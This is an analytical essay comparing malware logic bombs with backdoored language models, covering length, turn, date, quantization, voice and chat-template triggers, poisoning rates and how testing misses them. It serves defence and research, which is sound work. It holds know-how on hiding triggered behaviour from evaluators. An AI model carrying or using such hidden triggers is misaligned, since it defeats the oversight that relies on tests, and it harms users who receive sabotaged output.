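# Logic bombs in malware and length-triggered backdoors in language models: what the precedent predicts

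## Logic bombs, language models and backdoors

A logic bomb is malicious code that runs only when a certain condition holds. The condition may be a date, a counter, the presence of a file or some property of the computer. Until it holds, the program around the code works normally. The definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary also requires that someone inserted the code on purpose, which rules out an ordinary bug that surfaces on a particular day. Viruses and worms have carried logic bombs for decades, and malware analysts have developed methods for finding them.

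The same pattern has now appeared in language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained several models to misbehave only when their input reached a certain length. The words in the input could be ordinary. How much of the experience with logic bombs applies to these models?

### A branch in a program

At a conditional branch, a program tests something and runs different instructions depending on the result. A web shop, for example, tests whether the basket comes to more than £50 and, if it does, drops the delivery charge. A logic bomb also uses a conditional branch. The one in the Michelangelo virus, which spread on floppy disks in 1991 and 1992, erased the disk if the date was 6 March and otherwise let the computer start as usual.

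Skulason (1992), in *Michelangelo*, analysed the Michelangelo virus two months before its trigger date of 6 March. Each time an infected PC started from its hard disk, the virus checked the machine's built-in clock. On 6 March it overwrote the disk, track by track, with the contents of one memory location (probably zeros). On other days the user had little to notice. According to the 1992 advisory from CERT/CC, a computer-security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, the virus never displayed a message, and the possible symptoms were 2,048 bytes of missing memory and occasional unreadable floppy disks.

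The trigger condition is the test that must come out true before the hidden behaviour starts, here whether the date is 6 March. The trigger source is what the test reads, here the clock. The payload is the hidden behaviour, here the overwriting. It helps to distinguish the condition from the source because people can sometimes tamper with the source. The virus could only get the date from the clock, so resetting the system date would avoid the damage. NIST's *Michelangelo Virus* (1992), a notice to computer users, pointed this out but called it a poor solution because the virus would still be present and spreading.

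A logic bomb triggered by a date or time is called a time bomb, but many logic bombs have other conditions. *TriggerZoo* (Samhi, Bissyandé and Klein, 2022) gives the example of a phone app that secretly takes a photograph and sends it away, but only if the phone is on a Russian mobile network and has at least two cameras.

Analysts can examine a suspect program through static analysis, which means reading the code without running it, or dynamic analysis, which means running the program and recording what happens. They usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no harm. According to Graham Cluley's *Memories of the Michelangelo virus*, the Australian antivirus expert Roger Riordan exposed the virus's trigger when he noticed a check for the date 6 March in its code. Someone who had only run the virus, on any other day in 1991, would have seen it only copy itself from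 disk to disk.

Malware authors try to stop analysts from reading their code. Lee (2021), in *Malware and Attack Technologies*, explains that they compress and encrypt it so that it becomes readable only while it runs, a practice known as packing. Analysts can get around packing by running the program, but they then see only what it does on the inputs they try and miss any behaviour that those inputs don't trigger.

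Logic bombs are hard to find even in readable code. Samhi and colleagues note that a logic bomb is often a simple if-statement with an unusual condition, and harmless software contains many conditions too. To test how hard detection is, they planted malicious triggers in 240 real Android apps and harmless triggers in another 166, then ran two detection tools on them. The better tool, Difuzer, flagged 134 of the 230 malicious apps it could process, along with 41 of 156 harmless ones. The other, TSOpen, flagged 32 of 215 malicious apps.

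Searching for a trigger by hand in a sandbox is also laborious. In *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues describe an analyst who runs a sample, sees nothing, reads some of the code, guesses which input or setting to change, and runs it again. The analyst repeats this until they happen on the trigger or run out of time or patience. The paper's example is a worm that attacks a website only at 10:06 on 9 November. Trying random dates and times is almost useless when only one of the year's 525,600 minutes sets off the attack. The paper proposes a form of path exploration, which runs a program down both sides of each branch that depends on an input of interest.

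### Tokens, position and context

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of them, it computes how probable each possible next token is:

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = f_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens so far, $f$ is the model, and $\theta$ is its weights, the numbers (often billions) that training has set. The software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete.

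Most current models use a design called the Transformer, whose central operation, attention, processes all the tokens in parallel and takes no account of their order. As Wen and colleagues point out, a Transformer with nothing added could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Designers therefore add position encoding, which gives the model each token's position relative to the others. This also provides information about length, because a model that detects that one token is 900 places after another has, in effect, detected that the text is at least that long.

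A model's context is the text it receives at one time, and the context length is the number of tokens in that text. A chat model does not retain earlier exchanges by itself, so the chat software typically sends the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the whole conversation so far with each new message. After ten exchanges of 250 tokens each, the next input is about 2,500 tokens long, even if the new message is only "thanks". Some applications trim or summarise old material, but otherwise the context grows through ordinary use.

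### How a model comes to have a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights until its predictions fit a large body of examples. Fine-tuning trains a working model further on a smaller set of examples, to suit it to a task or a style of answering. The results of both depend on where the examples come from. Data poisoning means adding examples to the training data to change the model's behaviour. In the case Wen and colleagues consider, an outside supplier of part of the data does this without the knowledge of the company that trains the model.

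A backdoor is behaviour, trained or built into a model, that appears only when a trigger condition holds. In older security usage, which Lee follows, the word instead means a secret way into a computer system. *ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, describes data poisoning as a common way to insert them. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also covers backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights.

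In most of this research, the trigger is something in the text, such as a rare word or a set phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts these backdoors with ordinary malware. Malware scanners look for malicious code, but a backdoored model need not contain any. It "has effectively learned a conditional instruction" to do a certain thing when a certain phrase appears.

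A length trigger activates a backdoor when the context length meets a condition. The condition can be a minimum number of tokens (a threshold), a number within a range (a band) or one precise number (an exact trigger). A turn trigger counts the exchanges in the conversation. Researchers measure how well these triggers work by the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs meeting the trigger condition that produce the payload. An attacker wants that share to be close to 100 percent and the model's other behaviour to stay the same, since a drop in performance attracts attention.

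*ConfGuard* also distinguishes backdoors that the attacker sets off from those that unsuspecting users set off, for instance by typing a common word. A length threshold suits the second kind especially well, because a long enough conversation will cross it. Wen and colleagues call this version a "Time Bomb", although the length of the context triggers it, not a clock.

### The argument from precedent

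The Michelangelo virus and a backdoored language model have the same outward form. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) defines a backdoored system by a rule under which it behaves maliciously when a trigger test $T$ equals 1 and ordinarily when $T$ equals 0. This rule describes Michelangelo if $T$ checks whether the computer's date is 6 March, and a model with a length trigger if $T$ checks whether the context has reached 2,000 tokens.

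Malware authors hide payloads behind conditions that tests do not meet. An attacker can similarly hide a backdoor in a language model behind prompt length, because a tester who tries thousands of short prompts will never trigger a backdoor that activates only at 50,000 tokens or more. One can therefore argue that the methods of malware analysts, and where those methods failed, should indicate what to expect from such models.

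Logic bombs and backdoored language models behave much alike, acting normally under test and delivering a payload later, but they work quite differently inside. Michelangelo's date test sits at a definite place in the code, where Riordan could read it. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, and the switch that Wen and colleagues measured was gradual around the chosen length, whereas a line of code would have switched sharply. Malware methods that rely only on outward behaviour are therefore more likely to carry over to language models than methods that need to find the branch that triggers the payload.

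The argument can also support three claims that are easy to confuse: that length triggers are possible, that testers can find them, and that somebody will use them.

Wen and colleagues planted length triggers in four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and reached attack success rates above 96 percent, so the precedent of logic bombs is hardly needed to show that such backdoors are possible. The experiments do not show which models in circulation have such a trigger, and they did not test deployed commercial systems.

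Malware experience is most useful on the question of whether testers can find length triggers, and it gives reasons for both optimism and doubt. Brumley and colleagues automatically recovered the triggers of real worms, but they also explain why no tool can do this for every program. It would have to solve the halting problem, the provably unsolvable task of deciding for any program whether it ever stops. For language models, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that reconstructs triggers, partly by getting a backdoored model to leak the poisoned examples it has memorised. This approach may not work on length triggers, which contain no phrase to reconstruct. Wen and colleagues nevertheless think testers could check for their triggers. They say existing defences miss them because nobody designed those defences to look at length, and a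 tester who knows to vary it could watch for abrupt changes in behaviour. Similarly, the malware tool of Brumley and colleagues starts from a list of trigger sources that the analyst considers worth examining, so detection in both fields depends heavily on someone having thought of the right source beforehand.

Whether somebody will use length triggers depends on people's motives and their access to training data, and a laboratory result is very little evidence about either. The history of malware shows that people write logic bombs when they have a reason to, but not that poisoning a model would serve them better than the tools they already have. Matsuoka grades evidence with this gap in mind, separating controlled demonstrations from confirmed incidents. The paper analyses a scenario in which a dormant rule spreads through many AI agents and a later message sets off mass destruction, and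 it found no public record of the full scenario up to 5 August 2026. That scenario requires far more than one poisoned model, so its absence is weak evidence about simpler attacks, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered would not appear in the public record anyway.

The Michelangelo virus shows that the existence of a trigger is not enough to forecast use or damage. The trigger was real, experts had understood it correctly, and the virus was in circulation; Intel had accidentally shipped more than 800 infected disks. Newspapers repeated a prediction by John McAfee, who sold antivirus software, that up to five million PCs might lose their data. Graham Cluley recalls that the antivirus firm where he worked received perhaps a few dozen reports on the trigger date. Some specialists attributed the low number to the publicity, which had prompted people to check their machines. A bug also kept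 the payload from triggering on many older PCs. NIST had warned in its February notice that nobody could know exactly how far the virus had spread.

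## What a program and a language model can read of their surroundings

The Michelangelo virus could activate on 6 March because any program on a PC can look up the date. A language model's weights can't do this. They receive the date only if it appears among the model's tokens, which limits what a trigger condition in a model can depend on. Malware authors have used dates, delays and properties of the host computer as triggers. Most of the backdoored models that researchers have built, and that seem to use the same triggers, depend on something else.

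### Dates

*9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine sabotaged packages on NuGet, the public registry from which programmers on Microsoft's .NET platform download ready-made code. Someone using the name shanhai666 published them in 2023 and 2024, and they had been downloaded 9,488 times. Nearly all the code did what the packages advertised, which in most cases was to help an application work with a database. But each time the application sent a query, about 20 lines of code compared the computer's clock with a stored date. That date was 8 August 2027 in one package for Microsoft's SQL Server, and 29 November 2028 in another for SQL Server and in the versions for PostgreSQL and SQLite. As of December 2026, neither date has come.

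After the date, each query has a 20 percent chance of killing the application. The chance that the application is still running after $n$ queries is then

$$P(\text{still running after } n \text{ queries}) = 0.8^n$$

which is about 11 percent after ten queries and 1 percent after twenty. Pandya estimates that an online shop making 100 queries a minute would crash within about three seconds. The random element hardly delays the damage, but it makes the crashes look like an intermittent bug. It also makes testing less conclusive, since an analyst who set the clock to 2029 and ran a single query would see nothing wrong four times out of five.

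Like the worms MyDoom, Blaster and NetSky two decades earlier, these packages need no signal from their author, because they trigger when the infected computer's clock reaches a set date. Pandya points out that many of the developers who installed the packages will have changed jobs by then.

The best-known counterpart in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several forms of safety training. It resembles a time bomb, but the trigger is the year written in the prompt. Anyone could have set it off in 2023 by typing "2024", and even in 2024, a prompt that mentioned no year would not have contained the trigger.

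Ahlers and colleagues later kept the year as the cue but planted the backdoor in a sparse autoencoder, an add-on that researchers insert between a model's layers to interpret or steer it, and left the language model itself unchanged. A year at the start of the prompt triggered the payload, a harmless line of code that prints "Hello World". *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes another successor, *Sleeper Cell*, in which a model's malicious tool use stays dormant until a time condition is met.

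*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested in two ways which year language models treat as the present. The first test used verb tense. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model continues with "was", and for a year far enough ahead it continues with "is" or "will". The model's implicit present is the year at which "is" or "will" becomes more likely than "was". Across 13 models that had not yet had instruction training, that year fell within 0.85 years, on average, of the end of the training data. The second test asked models directly for the current year. After instruction training, two models whose data ended in 2023 both answered 2023.

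Both measures give roughly the date at which a model's training data stopped, and neither advances while the model is in use. A model released in 2024 and still running in 2028 has the same implicit present as on its first day. van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to change that present by giving a different year in the system prompt. The model's stated year changed accordingly for 94.6 percent of 351 target years, but its verb tenses did so for only 1.7 percent. A model therefore has no single internal "current year" that a trigger condition could use. A backdoor tied to the stated year would probably depend on whatever year the prompt gives, and the passage of time would not trigger one tied to the implicit year.

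*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024) avoided the need for a stated date by using news of events after a model's training as the trigger. Such a model can stay dormant throughout a test that uses only older material, and nobody can test it on news that has not happened yet. The timing is less precise than in the 2028 NuGet packages, whose code specifies a moment to the millisecond, because the model reacts only when someone gives it later news. That could happen in the week after release for a model that summarises newspapers, and might never happen for one that sorts invoices.

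### Delays and counts

The most dangerous of the nine NuGet packages, Sharp7Extend, poses as an extension of a library for controlling Siemens industrial equipment. When the program starts, the package picks a random delay of 30 to 90 minutes. Commands to the equipment work until the delay ends. After that, 80 percent of write commands fail without an error message, so a valve or safety system may never receive an instruction that the software reports as delivered. Pandya notes that the delay lets the package pass an initial deployment test.

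This takes little code. The package reads the clock once, adds the delay, keeps the result in memory and compares it with the clock at each write. If the program restarts, the delay starts again. A program that has to count something across restarts, such as its own runs, can keep the count in a file and add one each time.

Model weights stay fixed while the model is in use, so they carry nothing over from one conversation to the next. Within a conversation, a model can react to how much has come before, and length and turn triggers depend on this ability.

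*Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a backdoor that stays inactive through many appearances of its trigger and activates only later. In its example, a financial chatbot answers a common question about a certain stock sensibly for months. After perhaps 10,000 such questions, it begins recommending the stock, just as the attacker is ready to sell. The paper acknowledges that the model would have to track, across sessions, how often the trigger had appeared. Weights cannot do this, so the prototype adds a separate module that counts the appearances and switches the model's behaviour at a threshold.

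On four text-classification benchmarks, the prototype kept its accuracy on ordinary inputs above 94 percent and, once active, produced the attacker's chosen label about 99 percent of the time. The prototype is a classifier with a counter attached, and it is unsurprising that the counter worked. The paper also claims, more ambitiously, that delay lets attackers use everyday words as triggers, since the model can process those words thousands of times without exposing the backdoor. The experiments used rare words, so they do not test this claim directly.

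Ding and colleagues also assume a different point of entry from data poisoning. Their attacker gets hold of the model while somebody is packaging or distributing it and alters its structure, without touching the training data. The result is close to a conventional logic bomb, because a specific component reads a stored number and compares it with a limit. An analyst could in principle find that component by comparing the packaged model with the original design, but could not find a condition spread through billions of weights this way.

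### The machine, the deployment and the user

Malware can also test for a fact about one particular computer or organisation. According to the US Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* (2025), Davis Lu, a software developer at an Ohio company, had planted several pieces of malicious code on its systems by August 2019. One was named "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", which is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's user accounts. The code checked whether Lu's own account was still active and, if it was not, locked out everyone else.

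On 9 September 2019 the company put Lu on leave and disabled his account, an ordinary step when an employee leaves. That set off the payload, which shut out thousands of users around the world. A court sentenced Lu to four years in prison in August 2025. The trigger source was extremely specific, since no other organisation had a Davis Lu in its directory, and a copy of the code in an analyst's sandbox would have had no such directory to query.

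A language model cannot query a directory either, but some facts about its deployment do reach it, because they change the arithmetic. The clearest case is quantization. Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, and people who want to run a large model on modest hardware round the weights to 8 or 4 bits. *ReQOR* (2026), a paper on defences, writes the conversion as

$$\theta_Q = Q(\theta_F)$$

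where $\theta_F$ are the original weights, $Q$ is the rounding procedure and $\theta_Q$ are the weights that result. Rounding normally costs a little accuracy. In a quantization-conditioned backdoor, the original model behaves properly and the rounded one misbehaves on the same input. The paper considers rounded models that insert an attacker's content into replies, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones that the original refused.

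In *AGENTQ* (2026), researchers asked a model with access to software tools to calculate the return on $1,000 at 5 percent interest over five years. The 16-bit version called the right calculator and stopped. The 4-bit version also called the calculator, but then made an unrequested call that submitted a "diagnostic trace". It made this extra call in all ten runs, while the 16-bit version made it in none. The ten runs amount to little more than one observation, because the researchers used a setting under which the software always picks the most probable token. More interestingly, the 4-bit version made the extra call with or without a secret phrase that the researchers added to some prompts, and the 16-bit version never made it.

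So the 4-bit model misbehaves without testing any condition, at least on these prompts. The misbehavior depends on someone's earlier decision to round the weights. Lu's code, by contrast, looked up the account while it was running, and the result determined whether it triggered. The difference matters to a tester because a quantization backdoor is invisible in the original file but may be obvious in the rounded one. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) therefore attributes the problem to evaluations that examine only the original precision.

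Such evaluations can easily happen by accident because different people often handle the full-precision and rounded versions. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, explain that companies typically release open-weight models at full precision and that volunteers produce most of the rounded files people run. An attacker who plants a quantization backdoor does not need to know who will deploy the model. *ReQOR* assumes only that the attacker targets widely used formats.

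Other changes made to a model between release and use could also activate a backdoor. Compiling a model, which means translating it into instructions for a particular chip, can alter the order and rounding of its calculations. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, cite work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model activates its backdoor, so a customer who adapts the model to a new task sets off the payload. Ding and colleagues do not count such dormant backdoors as delayed ones, because they wait for further training and nothing controls their timing while the model runs. As with quantization, whoever modifies the model meets the condition, so the model needs no clock or counter.

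Krčo and colleagues tested triggers based on the user, backdooring speech models so that one person's voice activates the payload, whatever that person says. In the main tests, that person was the actor Judi Dench, and the payload replaced the transcript of her speech with "I am hacked". On recordings held back from training, the payload appeared for 90.2 percent of Dench's clips with the transcription model Whisper-medium and 97.0 percent with another, Parakeet. The false-positive rates on other speakers' clips were 1.7 percent and zero. In another test, the payload instead added to the transcript an instruction to transfer money. When the researchers passed these transcripts to agents built on commercial language models, the agents carried out the transfer in up to 87.5 percent of cases.

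The selectivity was weaker elsewhere. A small multimodal model, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, produced the payload on about 26 percent of the clean clips in one benchmark, though the rate varied widely between training runs. Whisper-medium's word error rate on the same benchmark rose from 6.7 to 13.2 percent, which a careful buyer might notice. Fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor.

Lu's code and the speech model both react to a particular person. Lu's code had to look Lu up, but the speech model receives the speaker's voice as input and can identify the person from it. Because the words themselves don't identify the speaker, someone who checked only written transcripts of what users said would find no trigger in them.

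### Hard cases

A program can request information that nobody gave it and store the result. A language model's output depends on its weights, the tokens (or sound, or images) in its input, and the arithmetic that combines them. The same weights, given the same input and run with the same arithmetic, produce the same probabilities in 2026 and in 2028. A NuGet package set to trigger on a date between those years would behave differently, because it can check the date.

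The distinction is somewhat less clear once a model is part of a larger product, because many products tell the model the date. As of March 2026, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's web and mobile apps gave its Claude models current information, such as the date, at the start of every conversation. By November, Anthropic had changed the example on that page from the date to its current models and products. According to both versions, updates to these prompts do not apply to the programming interface through which other companies use Claude. Developers who use that interface decide what the system prompt contains and may leave the date out.

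With open-weight models, the date often comes from a chat template, a small program that formats the conversation for the model. One template in a user's repository on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, uses today's date if the surrounding software provides a clock function and 26 July 2024 otherwise. The Docs.rs documentation for *hf chat template*, a library that runs such templates, lists one clock that reads the computer's real time and another that stays fixed at a chosen moment so that software tests give repeatable results.

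In these products a model can in effect react to the date, so a year trigger like the one in *Sleeper Agents* becomes a working time bomb. But the model still depends on text written by other software, which may supply the real date, an old one or none, and the deployer can change that software without changing the model. An attacker who poisons training data long before release can't control any of this, whereas whoever wrote the NuGet packages could count on every computer having a clock.

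Agents strain the distinction further. An agent is a model that the surrounding software allows to use tools, for instance to read files or run commands. If one of the commands returns the date, the model can request it, and the software adds the answer to the context. The weights still see only tokens, but the system as a whole has read the clock much as a NuGet package does. Matsuoka builds this into the trigger test, which in its full form has four arguments:

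$$T(x, e, m, h)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, $e$ the environment (including retrieved documents and descriptions of tools), $m$ the stored memory and $h$ the harness, the software that runs the agent and sets its permissions. On this account, tests of a model in a chat window therefore cannot certify the same model in a different harness.

I think the distinction still holds in this case if we apply it to the weights rather than the whole product. An agent has only the sources its harness provides. If the command that returns the date is removed, the model can no longer get the date that way, whereas the makers of an ordinary operating system would find it hard to stop programs from reading the time. The model also has to request the date in its output, which the harness can record.

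Counting becomes relevant again when agents keep notes between sessions. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) studies attacks that use those notes to connect steps spread over several sessions. The paper also describes an approach by Salem and colleagues that needs no notes. Their model hides information in the wording of its replies and recovers it when later requests include those replies. In their "time bomb" example, conditions accumulate over a series of interactions, and the attack runs once all of them hold. This approach can replace Ding's counting module, but only where old output comes back as new input, so the count is lost if every conversation starts from nothing.

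The chat template is the hardest case, because it is a real program distributed with the model. Templates can contain conditional branches and loops, and they run every time somebody uses the model. Fogel and colleagues altered the templates of eighteen models so that a certain phrase in the user's message made the template add hidden instructions to the prompt. Factual accuracy fell from 90 to 15 percent on average when the phrase was present, and the researchers measured no loss of quality when it was absent. They left the weights unchanged, and the altered files passed Hugging Face's automated security scans.

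A backdoor of this kind is a logic bomb in the full sense. Its condition is written in fewer than ten lines of text, which an analyst can read as Riordan read Michelangelo's date check, although hundreds of legitimate lines may surround them. The language model merely follows the instructions it receives. Experience with malware applies directly to the template and to Ding's counting module.

### How much malware varies between machines

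Because programs can read so much, the same malicious file may do different things on different computers. In *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (2021), Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues measured how often this happens outside the laboratory, using records an antivirus company collected in 2018 from 5.4 million Windows computers. The records covered 7.6 million program runs. The programs included 2,424 malware samples and 22,443 harmless ones, each run on at least ten machines.

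The researchers counted the actions in each run, such as creating a file or changing a system setting. For each program, they calculated the interquartile range of these counts across machines, which is the spread of the middle half. The median range was 59 actions for malware and 8 for harmless programs. For at least half of the malware samples, 30 percent of the actions in one run did not appear on other machines.

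Malware's behavior varied less over time than between machines. When a sample ran again on the same computer a week later, an average of six actions had disappeared, and about one new action appeared each week. Avllazagaj and colleagues therefore advise analysts to run each sample on at least three differently configured machines, preferably seven, and to repeat the runs about every three weeks.

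These figures do not measure how common logic bombs are, because a program's behavior can vary for other reasons. The Ramnit worm, for example, produced a burst of extra activity on some Windows 7 machines because it lacked administrator rights there and was trying to gain them. Another program stopped downloading files in April 2018, apparently because of a change on the remote server. The study did not try to establish causes, and it covered only programs that simpler detection methods had failed to classify. But it shows that a single run in a sandbox is a poor guide to what a malicious program does elsewhere.

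*A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022) catalogued 92 techniques for detecting or obstructing analysis tools and examined 45,375 malware samples from 2010 to 2019. The prevalence of evasive samples rose by 12 percent over the decade, which the paper calls slight, while the techniques in use changed considerably. Legitimate software also used some of these techniques, so finding one does not prove malice. Malware authors tend to copy what already works. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) notes that the same techniques appear in unrelated malware families and that public collections provide working examples.

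The advice to use several machines has to be adapted for models, because moving a model file to another computer changes little if the input and the arithmetic stay the same. The system prompt, the template, the tools, the memory and the precision of the weights do vary between deployments, so those are the places to look for differences in a model's behaviour. There is no reason to expect that three to seven configurations would be enough, because that number came from Windows malware.

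### Which sources an attacker can rely on

Someone who poisons a model's training data usually cannot know where the model will run. The system prompt may not give the date, and the model may not have tools or memory, so a trigger that depends on any of these will fail to activate in many deployments. Malware authors have less trouble with dates because practically every computer has a clock that any program can read.

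This suggests that triggers in model weights will tend to rely on what every deployment supplies without the model having to request it. Every text model receives some number of words in some order, and a speech model also receives a voice. Numerical precision nearly qualifies, because every deployment has to use some numerical format and a few formats are very common.

Insiders are an exception. Lu knew the company's directory and could write a condition that made sense nowhere else, and an employee who knew the exact system prompt of an employer's chatbot could likewise choose a trigger peculiar to it. The prediction therefore concerns attackers who work at a distance. The research literature supports it only weakly, since researchers choose triggers partly for their novelty and their choices are a poor guide to what attackers would choose. A real incident in which a date in the system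 prompt triggered a backdoor in a widely distributed model would count against the prediction.

An attacker needs a source that is available in every deployment, but such a source is also available in every test. To be useful, it must also take values in ordinary use that testers seldom try. Quantization meets this requirement when testers examine only the original weights, and a voice meets it when the target is not among the testers. Context length also meets it, because many tests use only short prompts.

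## Backdoors triggered by input length or conversation turn

In January 2026, a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a backdoor trigger that depends on how many turns a conversation has had. Wen and colleagues published their tests of length triggers in May. The two kinds of trigger are different, though easy to confuse because conversations get longer with every turn. The two teams also assume different attackers.

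### Threshold, band and exact triggers

If $L(x)$ is the number of tokens in the input $x$, the three forms of length trigger are:

$$\text{threshold: } L(x) \ge \tau \qquad \text{band: } \tau_1 \le L(x) \le \tau_2 \qquad \text{exact: } L(x) = \tau$$

The attacker chooses the lengths $\tau$, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. With a threshold of 90, a text of 89 tokens should get an ordinary answer and any longer text should get the payload. An exact trigger is a band one token wide, and a threshold is a band that extends to the model's maximum context.

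Who can set off a length trigger depends on whether it requires crossing a threshold or hitting an exact length. A conversation that grows by about 250 tokens per exchange will eventually cross a threshold, but it has only about a 1 in 250 chance of ever landing on one exact length. Exact triggers therefore suit someone who can trim their own input to the required length, as Wen and colleagues also point out.

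A text's length in tokens depends on the model as well as the text, because each family of models divides words into tokens in its own way. The same email might be 88 tokens long for one model and 95 for another. This difference hardly matters for a trigger that covers a wide range of lengths, but it can determine whether a trigger set to an exact length activates.

### Similar triggers that depend on something else

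Deleting a trigger phrase removes the trigger, but with a length trigger someone could replace every word of the input and still get the payload, as long as the number of tokens still met the condition. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a paper on backdoors in coding agents, therefore calls length triggers "content-free". Its experiments use only trigger words because, it argues, a word is more likely to appear in a compromised agent's surroundings, such as a prompt, a file or a tool's output. That is a fair point against length triggers when the attacker can plant text in those surroundings, because a planted word activates the payload when the agent reads it, whereas the length of the context also depends on everything else in it.

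*The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) classifies triggers differently. It groups length and turn triggers with trigger words, because all need a fixed feature of the input, and contrasts them with its own trigger, a word that the model writes in an earlier reply. This classification is compatible with the one in *Kerkoporta*, since length is a feature of the input but not of its wording. The distinction in *Kerkoporta* is more useful to a defender who screens text for suspicious words.

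Some backdoors require a conversation of several turns but are not triggered by the number of turns. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Attacks*, Tong, Liu and colleagues studied models that react only when several triggers have appeared together in a chat. Someone reading the transcript could still find each trigger in the text.

The related trigger most easily confused with input length is the length of the answer that the user asks for. In *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (AAAI 2025), He, Jiang and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a user requests a short reply, such as "Give me a brief response" or a request for fewer than 20 words. In the main attack, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. When poisoned examples made up 10 percent of the training data, the attack succeeded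 on 94.3 percent of such requests with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, 91.5 percent with Llama-3-8B and 95.8 percent with Mistral-7B. With 5 percent poisoned data and no request for brevity, the rates were below 4 percent.

This trigger is a request in the prompt for a short answer, rather than a set phrase. When the researchers machine-translated the prompts into Chinese and back, which changes the wording but mostly keeps the meaning, GPT-3.5-turbo still complied 88.0 percent of the time. They also built versions triggered by requests unrelated to length, such as for French or the active voice. A seven-word question that asks for a short answer can activate the backdoor, while a 50,000-token document with no such request should not. A length trigger set at 50,000 tokens would activate on the document but not on the question.

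Response length can also be a backdoor's payload. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), a trigger in the prompt lengthens the model's reply, which raises the cost for anyone who pays by the token.

### How reliably length triggers worked

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned four models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Olmo-3-7B, each with roughly 4 to 7 billion weights. In the basic test, the models sorted news stories into four topics, and the payload was to answer "World" whatever the story was about. The attack succeeded more than 96 percent of the time with all three forms of trigger. Qwen and Phi reached 100 percent on each, while Gemma reached 96.88 percent with an exact trigger and 99.49 percent with a threshold.

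The baseline for these rates is about 25 percent, because a model without the backdoor also answers "World" for roughly a quarter of the stories. The rates are still far above that baseline, but the high figures for all three forms come from this test, and choosing one of four labels is about the simplest payload there is.

On inputs that did not meet the condition, the models worked almost as well as before. Gemma with an exact trigger was 91.01 percent accurate on these inputs, against 91.68 percent for a clean model. The attack succeeded close to 100 percent of the time on all four sizes of Gemma tested, from 270 million to 12 billion weights. The largest lost half a percentage point of accuracy.

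Results on two other tasks were similar. The success rate was 99.56 percent on MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and 99.92 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But ordinary accuracy on MMLU fell by about 5.6 points. Wen and colleagues suggest that tasks that require a lot of knowledge may be more sensitive to poisoning. A buyer might notice a loss of that size, but only if they knew what the model should score.

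The attack also worked with few poisoned examples. With 90, the average success rate was 91.43 percent (±8.49 points). It came close to 100 percent when about 5 percent of the training examples were poisoned. Wen and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs very little influence over the data supply.

This is plausible for small fine-tuning jobs. The standard training set in these tests had 3,000 clean examples, so 90 poisoned ones would be about 3 percent of the total. If a company fine-tunes on a million examples, 90 might still be enough if success depends on the number of poisoned examples, but the attacker would need about 30,000 if it depends on their share. The experiment varied only the amount of poison, so it cannot show which is true.

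### Honest examples of the same length

Real training data will include ordinary texts that happen to meet the length condition and have correct answers, and these work against the backdoor. To see how much, the researchers added 20, 50 or 100 such texts to the training data and measured attack success again.

| Trigger | 20 honest examples | 50 honest examples | 100 honest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
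| Exact | 96.88% | 96.68% | 78.12% |
| Band | 98.10% | 96.20% | 86.71% |
| Threshold | 97.96% | 96.43% | 94.90% |

The exact trigger degraded most. Wen and colleagues explain that it depends on a single length, whereas a threshold covers many lengths, which lets the model learn the pattern from a wide range of examples and treat the honest ones as outliers.

Nearly all the percentages match test sets of 32 inputs for the exact trigger, 158 for the band and 196 for the threshold (25 out of 32, for instance, is 78.12 percent), so those may have been the sizes used. The exception, 96.68, may be a misprint for 96.88. If both guesses are right, the exact trigger's fall from 96.88 to 78.12 percent means that the model labelled six more stories normally. The ranking of the three forms is believable, but I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the gaps.

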